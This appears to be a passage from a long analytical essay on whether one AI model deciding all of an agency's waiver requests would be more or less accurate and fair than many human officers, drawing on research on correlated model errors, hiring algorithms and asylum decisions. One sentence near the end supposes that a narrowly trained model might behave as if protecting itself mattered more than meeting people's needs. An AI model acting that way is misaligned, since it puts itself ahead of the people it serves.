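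However, a model that rereads its own work doesn't always approve it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports that self-review caught a larger share of errors than any other arrangement in its experiment. It did so by rejecting many answers, including 35% of those that were already correct, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy. Self-review took 6.6 rejections to produce one useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. A self-reviewing model at the agency might therefore catch some wrong refusals while reopening many sound decisions.

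A different reviewer may also help just because it is more capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from using a different model or a more capable one. The errors were also planted, whereas the agency needs to catch mistakes the model makes on its own.

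### Finding and fixing a shared error

A large advantage of shared errors is that finding one reveals the others. Suppose auditors check 200 requests, ten of each type. If the model mishandles every bereavement request, all ten of those files will be wrong and the fault will be obvious. If the same number of errors is scattered at random, the auditors will find about ten mistakes with nothing in common. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring. When every firm uses the same algorithm, investigators can trace discrimination to its ranking, but with many algorithms the outcome depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

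Errors are also quicker to fix, because the agency can change one prompt and rerun the 50,000 bereavement files within days. It would then have to recheck the other types of file, in case the new instruction changed those decisions too.

This advantage depends on someone looking for errors. When 400 officers refuse what 600 would grant, supervisors can notice the conflict without knowing who is right. If a single model refuses all such cases, no conflict appears, and few applicants may appeal if the refusal letters sound reasonable. Auditors may also miss a fault if they group cases differently from the model. For example, the model might handle most bereavement cases correctly but get them wrong when the applicant has lost a grandparent, and a sample of ten bereavement files might not include such a case.

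A single decider can also fail to gather evidence that it is wrong. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to using one algorithm everywhere may be that it explores too little. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky results can lead them all to avoid the better option, and nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. When the simulation divided people into groups with separate records, society as a whole identified the better option more often.

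Something similar could happen with waivers. If some officers excuse people who blame a confusing form, the agency can later see whether those people file on time once it sends them a clearer one. If one model refuses them all, the agency won't get this evidence unless it deliberately grants waivers to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes the group worse off

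In the discussion so far, switching to one model has not changed the expected number of errors. But when deciders compete for the same people, all using one model can make decisions worse overall, even if the model is more accurate than any single officer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own recruiter or with an algorithm. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

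The theorem needs two further conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better, on average, when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because that rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though both firms would do better if they both kept their recruiters.

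The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between using it too and using its own recruiter. When both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does only as well as it would with its own recruiter against a rival using the algorithm. If both used their own recruiters, each would face a weaker rival and do better. When the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than they would with their own recruiters. Each firm ignores that its own better choice leaves a worse pool for the other. The second firm to hire also suffers from the algorithm's mistakes, because if the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, that firm gets that candidate.

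The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total value was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm than with two recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another it can help when there are many candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that firms choosing their own sources of advice always achieve at least half the best possible total value, provided that no hire has negative value and every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that firms can do much better if they account for their rivals' use of the algorithm instead of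 following its ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the original theorem, now regard the gap as modest and confined to particular conditions. They find it implausible that either recruiters or algorithms make independent errors, and the more recruiters' errors overlap, the less is lost by sharing an algorithm. A shared algorithm could also pool many separate estimates, and one that did so performed best in their simulations.

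The theorem doesn't apply to the agency's waivers, because granting one applicant a waiver doesn't take it away from another. A more accurate model simply makes fewer errors there. The theorem would matter if several regional offices each had a few emergency grants to award and chose from the same pool of applicants. If they all used the same ranking, a deserving person whom the model placed too low would lose to weaker applicants at every office.

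### Do different models make different mistakes?

An agency worried about shared errors could use one company's model to decide requests and another company's model to check its decisions. This helps only if the two models make mistakes on different requests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from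 Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Their third test was closer to applying a standard. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because if a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

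More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, which is the variance formula turned round:

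*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

By this measure, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss, with nine models equivalent to only about two independent judges.

The weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models, but the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time. If these figures held for the agency, a strong second model with a 5% error rate would miss about 29,000 of the 50,000 errors and wrongly flag about 21,000 correct decisions. A weaker but more independent model would miss about 24,000 errors but wrongly flag about 316,000 correct decisions, so it would be of little use if staff had to resolve every flagged case.

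In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro concludes that they act like "a single oracle with noise".

The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models share. Spiro defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered close to 50% would both be off by about half on every question, in the same direction as each other. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even if they had no particular fault in common. The shared tendency towards "yes" is better evidence of a shared fault, because averaging the three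 models' answers would not remove it.

Spiro also looked for the models' errors in people's forecasts. On 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched, forecasters on the website Metaculus later moved towards the models' answers, but no further than their movement towards the truth could explain. The test was too small to detect a modest influence. Across five topics, people's errors already resembled the models' errors before the launch, which suggests that the models may have learned them from human writing. Five topics is a very small sample, but if this explanation is right, an agency that replaces its officers with a model could remove the random variation in their decisions but keep much of their shared bias.

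### Shared faults or hard questions?

Two models can fail on the same questions merely because those questions are hard. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering each question in the hard half correctly. Each model is then wrong on 25% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on about 6% of the questions, but both are wrong on 12.5%. Their errors look correlated, even though one model's mistake on a given hard question doesn't make the other's more likely.

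In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, and estimated how hard each question was. On the first set of questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the second set, some remained, and the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had developed them more than what they were good at.

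But the correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated, because the method treated any question they all failed as a hard one. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Similarity is therefore hardest to measure when all the available models are alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as difficulty and check whether other reasonable choices change the result.

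Hossain and colleagues corrected their own data in a similar way, using weaker models to estimate which items were hard. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one set of comparisons and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This suggests that the strongest models really are similar, although items that are easy for a weak model and hard for a strong one could still distort the correction.

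When an agency chooses a second reader, the number of requests that both readers get wrong matters more than why they get them wrong. In the half-hard test example, a second model catches only half of the first model's errors, although a calculation based on accuracy alone would predict three-quarters. The cause matters more when the agency decides what to try next, because an experienced officer might catch errors that come from a fault the models share, but may also fail on files that are simply hard. The agency could find out by giving both models and several officers a few hundred requests whose right answers its senior staff had already settled, and counting how many each pair of readers both got wrong.

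## Is uniform judgement fairer?

Two ways of deciding cases can produce the same number of errors and still differ in fairness, because fairness also depends on who bears the errors and why two people with the same story get different answers. Robert Jackson, then US attorney general, told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the personality of the judge who hears the case. Replacing 1,000 officers with one model would largely remove the luck of which officer decides a case, but critics worry that people the model misjudges would get the same wrong answer every time they applied.

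### The luck of the draw

US immigration judges decide asylum claims by people who fear persecution at home, and the courts say they assign these cases at random. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 judges. They compared judges in the same courthouse who decided claims by people from the same country. The table shows the share of claims that the strictest judge and the most generous judge each granted.

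| Court and applicants | Strictest judge | Most generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |

The two New York judges worked in the same suite of offices. Across the country, female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. The judge's sex still made a difference when the researchers held other factors constant.

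Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that an unusual judge may be the one deciding correctly. But two judges who grant 5% and 88% of similar claims can't both be close to right, unless the law permits almost any answer. TRAC, a research project that tracks these courts, reports in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that the gaps have lasted. Over six years, one San Francisco judge denied 1.3% of claims and another denied 91.6%. Some judges now hear specialised sets of cases, which may explain part of the spread.

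The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found the same problem in insurance, and later wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. He recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that he had many underwriters price the same cases. Executives at the company expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and the company's claims adjusters differed by 43% on what to pay for identical claims. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by three and a half years. The temperature outside can also affect a sentence, according to an interview in McKinsey Quarterly.

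An applicant who loses because of the weather or the judge's temperament has a complaint even if her claim was weak, since someone with an equally weak claim won. A model that answers consistently would remove that complaint.

### Consistency by refusal

Decision-makers can also become consistent by refusing nearly everyone. US immigration judges denied 50% of the asylum claims they decided in June 2024 and 94% in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026). If judges grant a share *p* of claims, two judges picked at random to hear the same claim will disagree at most 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time. This limit on how often like cases could be treated differently fell from 50% to about 11% between those two months, whether or not judges had become any better at recognising refugees. By August 2025 the grant rate had halved in a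 year, from 38.2% to 19.2%, but the limit was still about 31%, and TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) still found wide disparities between judges.

A model could become consistent in the same way, by refusing all 10,000 applicants whose letters went to an old address. Suppose all of them deserved a waiver, and the officers would have granted 6,000 and refused 4,000. Under the model, the 6,000 lose their waivers. The 4,000 gain nothing, except that they are no longer treated worse than others in the same position. Equal treatment has some value, but each applicant also deserved the right decision, and the model gets more of their cases wrong than the officers would have.

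A uniform refusal may still be easier to fight. If one model refuses all 10,000 applicants, they share a grievance and have a reason to organise, and some may be constituents, clients or relatives of people who can help. If individual officers decide the same cases and refuse 4,000, each person refused can easily conclude that she filled in the form badly.

### Shut out everywhere

The best-known objection to uniform decisions comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who warned in 2022 about "algorithmic leviathans". They had in mind a company whose software screens applicants for a large share of all employers, or rates borrowers for most lenders. Hedden and Raghavan have replied to this objection.

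Creel and Hellman begin by conceding that an employer can have a silly policy without wronging the people she turns away. Suppose she interviews only people who enjoy puns. A rejected applicant would have to argue that she owes it to *him* to pursue her own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why she would owe him that. She does wrong him if she promised to use other criteria, or if she is really selecting by race or sex, but then the wrong lies in the broken promise or the discrimination.

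A silly test becomes a more serious problem when every employer uses it. Creel and Hellman expect this to happen by accident, because machine learning systems pick up coincidences in their training data. If the few graduates of a small college in a lender's records all happened to default, the lender's model may learn to refuse that college's graduates. One such lender is only a nuisance to a reliable borrower from that college, but if most lenders use the model, or train their own on the same records, that borrower may be unable to get a loan anywhere. Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of so much of working or financial life requires a justification, and a coincidence in old data doesn't provide one. Accuracy may not be enough either, since it shows only that the test serves the employers' own aims.

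That concession doesn't apply to the agency. An employer may hire people who like puns, but an official who decides waivers must apply the statute. If he refuses an applicant because she wrote in purple ink, he wrongs her, because the law entitled her to a decision based on her reasons for filing late. Under a public standard like "good cause", even a single arbitrary decision is a wrong, and using one model everywhere repeats it.

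In later work Creel based the objection on contractualism, the moral theory associated with T.M. Scanlon, under which an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise her unpublished manuscript, people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion without merely moving it on to other people. In the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she asks whether the unfairness depends on any link with bias, and Hedden and Raghavan report that she thinks it can't be reduced to discrimination. The excluded people may have nothing in common except that the model misjudges them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024), which Creel co-wrote, argues similarly that equal opportunity requires many different openings, so that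 no single test becomes a bottleneck.

### Four million job applications

For some years the evidence for this worry came from experiments. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others used US census data to show that models trained on shared data produced more uniform outcomes for the same people, as described in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kathleen Creel*. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions, using about 4.2 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers.

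Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other people who had played the games. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored below 0.5, about 42% on average, received no recommendation, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

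Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, compared with about 3% if each application had had an independent 42% chance of rejection. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. But even the least successful applicant passed 52 of the 495 models.

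The excess has several possible causes. A few dozen models served more than one employer, so some people received the same verdict twice. The company also kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year, even when different models assessed them. Some applicants may also have suited few of the jobs. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026) quotes one of them, Sarah Bana, as saying there is "no causal evidence in our paper."

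Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up résumés to 108 large US firms. They take this as a sign that the clustering occurs only with shared algorithms. But the earlier researchers had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who shared nothing would still tend to reject some of the same people.

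The same data show that one company's screening can look fair overall but be unfair for particular jobs. US regulators become suspicious when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Yet about 11% of the positions with enough data fell below the 80% line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The games never asked about race. Bana's guess is that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for it, and she mentions a balloon-popping game that measures appetite for risk, which can be different for someone at the poverty line.

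### When the number of places is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan think the objection about exclusion fails, at least for jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if they do, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. The runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the second, because the person who beat her has already taken a job.

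Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With a shared algorithm there are six possible rankings, and C misses out only in the two that place her last, a chance of one in three. With two separate algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out if the first firm ranks someone else top (a two in three chance) and the second firm prefers the other remaining candidate to her (a one in two chance). Her chance of missing out is therefore also one in three, or 12 of the 36 pairs.

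A candidate can come second on every firm's list and still end up without a job, if each firm has a different favourite. So separate algorithms may not protect people better than a shared one, even though every firm would have to turn her down.

The same reasoning applies to groups. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, employers who all use the same algorithm are guaranteed to leave a whole group without jobs, while a mixture of algorithms might leave every group with some. If no algorithm is that extreme, using the same one guarantees that every group gets some jobs, while a mixture doesn't guarantee this. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to regard either situation as more realistic.

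Even when the number of people left without a place is fixed, who they are can change. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies colleges that choose from the same applicants but agree more about some groups than others. Suppose that two colleges each accept the better half of each of two equal-sized groups. They judge the first group independently, so both reject a quarter of its members. They agree on every score in the second group, so both reject the same half. Each college accepts the same share of both groups, but members of the second group are twice as likely to end up without a place.

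Castera and colleagues prove that a group's risk of missing out on a place rises as colleges agree more about its members and falls as they agree more about other students. But more agreement also lets more students into their first choice. A shared algorithm could make the risk unequal in this way if its data were much more informative about some people than about others, and checking one college at a time would not reveal the problem.

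### When there is no quota

The number of waivers is not fixed, so the agency could grant all million requests or none. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument does not apply in such cases. They write that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, people would be more likely to find work under separate algorithms, but only because there would be more jobs. They find that unrealistic for hiring, but the waiver standard works that way.

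Suppose five independent offices each wrongly refuse 20% of the deserving people who apply. The chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use one model that wrongly refuses 20%, the chance is 20%. Out of 100,000 deserving people who try every office, 32 are refused by all five when the offices decide independently, and 20,000 when they share the model.

Human offices are never fully independent, so the first figure makes them look better than they are. Suppose officers everywhere are sceptical about one excuse, such as depression, which a tenth of applicants give. They refuse 70% of those applicants and about 14% of the rest, so the overall refusal rate is still 20%. The table compares all three arrangements.

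| | Independent offices | Officers who share a prejudice | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong refusals per person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly refused by at least one office | 67% | 59% | 20% |
| Wrongly refused by all five | 0.032% | 1.7% | 20% |

A common prejudice multiplies the number of people shut out everywhere by about fifty, but the number is still less than a tenth of what it is under the shared model. The average number of wrong refusals is the same in every case, but under the shared model they all fall on one person in five.

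Which arrangement is fairer depends on what the offices provide. If any one office can solve an applicant's problem, she needs only one approval, and independent offices are far better for her. If each office controls a different benefit, she loses something with every refusal. Independent offices spread these losses, so most people lose one or two benefits and hardly anybody loses all five. There is a good case for spreading the losses, because losing the fifth benefit usually hurts more than losing the first.

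Independent offices also make it easier for people who don't deserve a waiver to get one. If each office wrongly grants 20% of bad requests, someone who tries all five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 20% if the offices share a model. A legislature that cares mostly about rejecting bad requests might therefore prefer the shared model.

The agency in the example is a single office that makes one decision about each missed deadline, so an applicant faces the model again only if she misses another. Someone with a recurring illness may miss a deadline every other year. When officers made the decisions, she could predict little about the next one from an earlier refusal. If the model gives her illness too little weight, it will do so each time until the agency changes the model.

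Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards as another case without a quota, since every awards show could honour the same actor. They expect competition to limit the damage, because people would watch only the first show if all of them agreed, which would give later shows a reason to differ. Government offices don't compete for an audience, and an official who departs from the model's answer may have to explain why. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because decisions there are structured differently from hiring decisions.

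### Is a chance worth having?

Someone might defend the thousand officers by saying that they gave everybody a chance. The philosopher John Broome argues that when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates for a job usually have unequal claims, because some would do it better. In that case, Broome would favour a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims better odds. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this, and add that even if it did, that wouldn't count against a shared algorithm. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, always hiring the first comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

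Broome's argument is even weaker for waivers. A lottery is a fair way to choose between two patients when there is only one kidney, but every applicant who qualifies for a waiver can get one. The law entitles applicants with good cause to a waiver, so a 60% chance of one isn't enough, and applicants without good cause aren't entitled even to a chance.

A chance of acceptance has some value as insurance against a decider who may be wrong. But an applicant may have the same insurance before the agency picks its model. If six in ten of the available models would accept her story, and she doesn't know which one the agency will choose, her chances are the same as with a random officer when six in ten officers would accept it. Once the agency has chosen, though, trying again after a refusal is less likely to help her than if she could get a different officer.

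Creel defines a chance more narrowly, so that a job applicant has had one only if the applicant's score guarantees that a person will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan object that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They allow that being considered by a person might be good in itself, and Creel takes no position on this. If it is, the agency's model deprives everyone of it equally, including the people whose requests it grants.

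Hedden and Raghavan also question whether varied judgement spreads luck among people over the years. Suppose that one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. The next year, everyone's circumstances change and both rankings reverse, so the firms hire C and A. B is rejected both times, whereas a shared algorithm that reversed its ranking would have put a different person last in the second year. A shared algorithm therefore helps people whose circumstances change in ways it detects, but not an applicant with a chronic illness that it misjudges.

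### Correcting a general rule

Aristotle gave a different reason to distrust uniform treatment in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so they write for the usual one. Aristotle thought that in an unusual case, a judge should correct the law and decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had known of the case. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

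The legislature built equity into the statute through the good-cause waiver, which lets an official make an exception to the general deadline for someone like the paramedic. A single model can do this too. Aristotle compared equity to a lead ruler that bends to fit each stone, and such a ruler gives the same result whenever it meets the same shape. A model that weighs every detail by one method likewise satisfies both Aristotle's demand for attention to the case and Robert Jackson's demand for equal treatment.

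The model's way of weighing cases is itself general, and it will also go wrong in some unusual ones. Equity matters most in cases that lawmakers didn't foresee, and the people who trained and tested the model probably didn't foresee many of them either. A few of the thousand officers might have recognised such a case from their own lives, though only their own applicants would have benefited. If one model decides every case and misinterprets an excuse, no applicant with that excuse gets equity unless a person has the power to correct the error.

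### Effort and gaming

Fairness also depends on what people can do to improve their results, and a shared algorithm may leave them too little control. Someone rejected by one firm can normally practise for the next interview, but practising doesn't help if the next firm receives the same score. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature, since a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications. But pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, which suggests that some real systems aren't far from the caricature.

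They also point out that control isn't always fair. When firms use different algorithms, people who send more applications tend to find better matches, and wealthier people can usually send more. Suppose that half of all colleges accept only the SAT, an American entrance exam, and the other half accept only the ACT, another entrance exam. A student with time and money can prepare for both and compete in two pools. If every college accepts either exam, that advantage disappears, because students who can prepare for only one exam can also apply anywhere.

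The opposite worry is that people will have too much control, because everyone can tailor their behaviour to the same judge. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming a test greatly raises a candidate's score on that test, while real improvement slightly raises their score on every test. Gaming is most worthwhile when there is only one test, but candidates still have a reason to do it when there are several, because they can pick one firm and game its test.

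A waiver applicant could improve their case by getting a letter from the hospital, or game the decision by finding out which wording the model tends to approve. When applications went to a randomly assigned officer, applicants had good reason to get the letter, since it would persuade almost any officer. If one model decides every application, the right wording may work as well as the letter.

### Who learns the rule?

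Anyone who can keep testing a hidden rule that never changes can easily discover it. Suppose the model excuses people who couldn't afford the fare to the agency's office, but only if their savings are below an unpublished cut-off between $1 and $1,000. Someone who could file repeatedly would first claim to have $500. If the model grants that request, the cut-off is higher, so she tries $750 next. If it refuses, she tries $250. Each answer halves the remaining range, and ten tries are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

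A law firm or claims agent with hundreds of clients can find the cut-off by noting which honest requests succeed, whereas most people miss a deadline only once or twice in their lives and never get ten tries. The same method would have failed with the officers. Each had a different cut-off, so the results would have been inconsistent, and the firm couldn't choose which officer would read the next file.

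Professional help already makes a great difference with human judges. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that asylum seekers with a lawyer or other representative won 45.6% of their cases, compared with 16.3% for those without one. Part of the gap may be due to lawyers picking stronger cases. But good lawyers also find evidence and experts on conditions in the client's country, which gives the judge a better basis for deciding. An adviser who knows the model's cut-off can get a client approved without improving the basis for the decision. The adviser can tell a client with $600 which expenses to pay before she applies, while another applicant with $600 and no adviser is refused.

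Lawyers also learn about human judges, and TRAC has published the denial rates of individual immigration judges since 2006. That knowledge is less useful to a client because she can't choose her judge. When a single model decides every case, knowledge of that model is useful in all of them, so the knowledge becomes more valuable to a firm as its number of clients grows.

If the agency can find the cut-off, it could narrow the gap by publishing it. The woman with $600 would then know as much about the cut-off as the law firm does. People willing to lie about their savings would also learn it, although those with a good adviser already knew.

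## Who makes the value choices, and when?

An agency that discovers a hidden savings cut-off can publish it, because a cut-off is a single number. Most of the value choices in "good cause" are harder to find. Suppose a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition that flares up without much warning, files her form twelve days late after a week in hospital. It is the fourth deadline she has missed in two years. Her record might count against her, since she knew she might fall ill and could have filed early, or it might only show how ill she is. The statute doesn't specify how much weight illness should get against repeated lateness, so somebody else has to decide.

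When officers handled the requests, one of them decided this while looking at her file. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how automation moved such choices away from individual officials, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials had once judged each case themselves. Later they worked through screens that limited their options, and eventually software decided nearly every case. The remaining staff designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public. The designers still used discretion when they turned the words of a statute into code.

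A language model moves the choice further from the official at the counter. Someone who could read the Dutch designers' code could find the line that contained a given choice, but no line in a language model sets how much weight the woman's illness gets relative to her lateness. People in at least two organisations influence that weighting.

| Stage | Who decides | Who can see the choice |
|---|---|---|
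| Written principles | The developer's policy staff | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Labelling of training examples | Paid workers, or another model | The developer, and outsiders if it releases the data |
| Training | Engineers choose the method, but nobody picks the resulting weight | Nobody directly, though testers can infer it |
| Prompt | An agency official | Agency staff |
| Cut-off for granting a waiver | Whoever sets up the software | Agency staff who know where to look |
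| New version | The developer and the agency's buyers | Often nobody, until decisions change |

### What developers write down

Anthropic's principles for its Claude models resemble a standard more than a rulebook. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they "generally" favour good values and judgement over strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but note that rules misfire in cases nobody foresaw. They think rules make most sense where errors are very serious, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

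Developers also have a reason to prefer judgement that doesn't apply to lawmakers, which is that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour in general. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might start to behave as if protecting itself mattered more than meeting people's needs. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a lead author of the constitution, gave another reason in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking only for himself. He said that models already understand moral common sense, and that forcing them to follow someone's attempt to systematise it can in effect make them dumber.

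By these criteria, the waivers are a mixed case. One wrong refusal is rarely catastrophic, which favours judgement, but a claims agent with hundreds of clients can learn to exploit a flexible standard, so there is also a case for a rule.

Principles this general can't determine how much a fourth late form should count against someone who is ill, but they do affect who decides. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the right of operators, the organisations that build services on the model, to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If the agency's prompt tells the model to count earlier lateness heavily, the model therefore has a reason to comply.

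OpenAI's Model Spec reads more like legislation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and default behaviour, and that it changes as OpenAI finds "new cases that require specification". Holmes expected judges to fill in the law of negligence in much the same way.

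The two companies may differ less than their documents suggest. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI agrees that an AI should usually analyse ethical situations case by case, without treating ethical frameworks rigidly. He describes alignment as having three poles: general principles, operational policies and personality. He counts the Model Spec's rules as policies, along with some of the safety rules in Anthropic's constitution.

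Both documents are public, unlike the private views of a thousand officers. But people may still not understand them. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought its constitution was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version better suited to those readers. A Lawfare article adds that no democratic process produced these documents and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

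Anthropic has asked outsiders for advice on a rewrite. Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026) describes a two-day session on it, where the writer urged the company to borrow more from case law and proposed a board of human adjudicators. The board would work like an independent judiciary, with authority over changes and remedies. A published decision about chronic illness and repeated lateness would give the agency more guidance than a general instruction to weigh everything that matters.

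### Which answer is better?

Developers turn principles into behaviour partly through comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads two possible answers to the same message and picks the better one. Developers then train the model to give more answers like it. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot what to do about an employee with Crohn's disease whose report is late for the fourth time. One answer recommends patience and the other a formal warning. An annotator who prefers patience has given illness a little more weight against repeated lateness. The annotator has probably never heard of the agency, but many such choices could affect how the model reads the woman's file.

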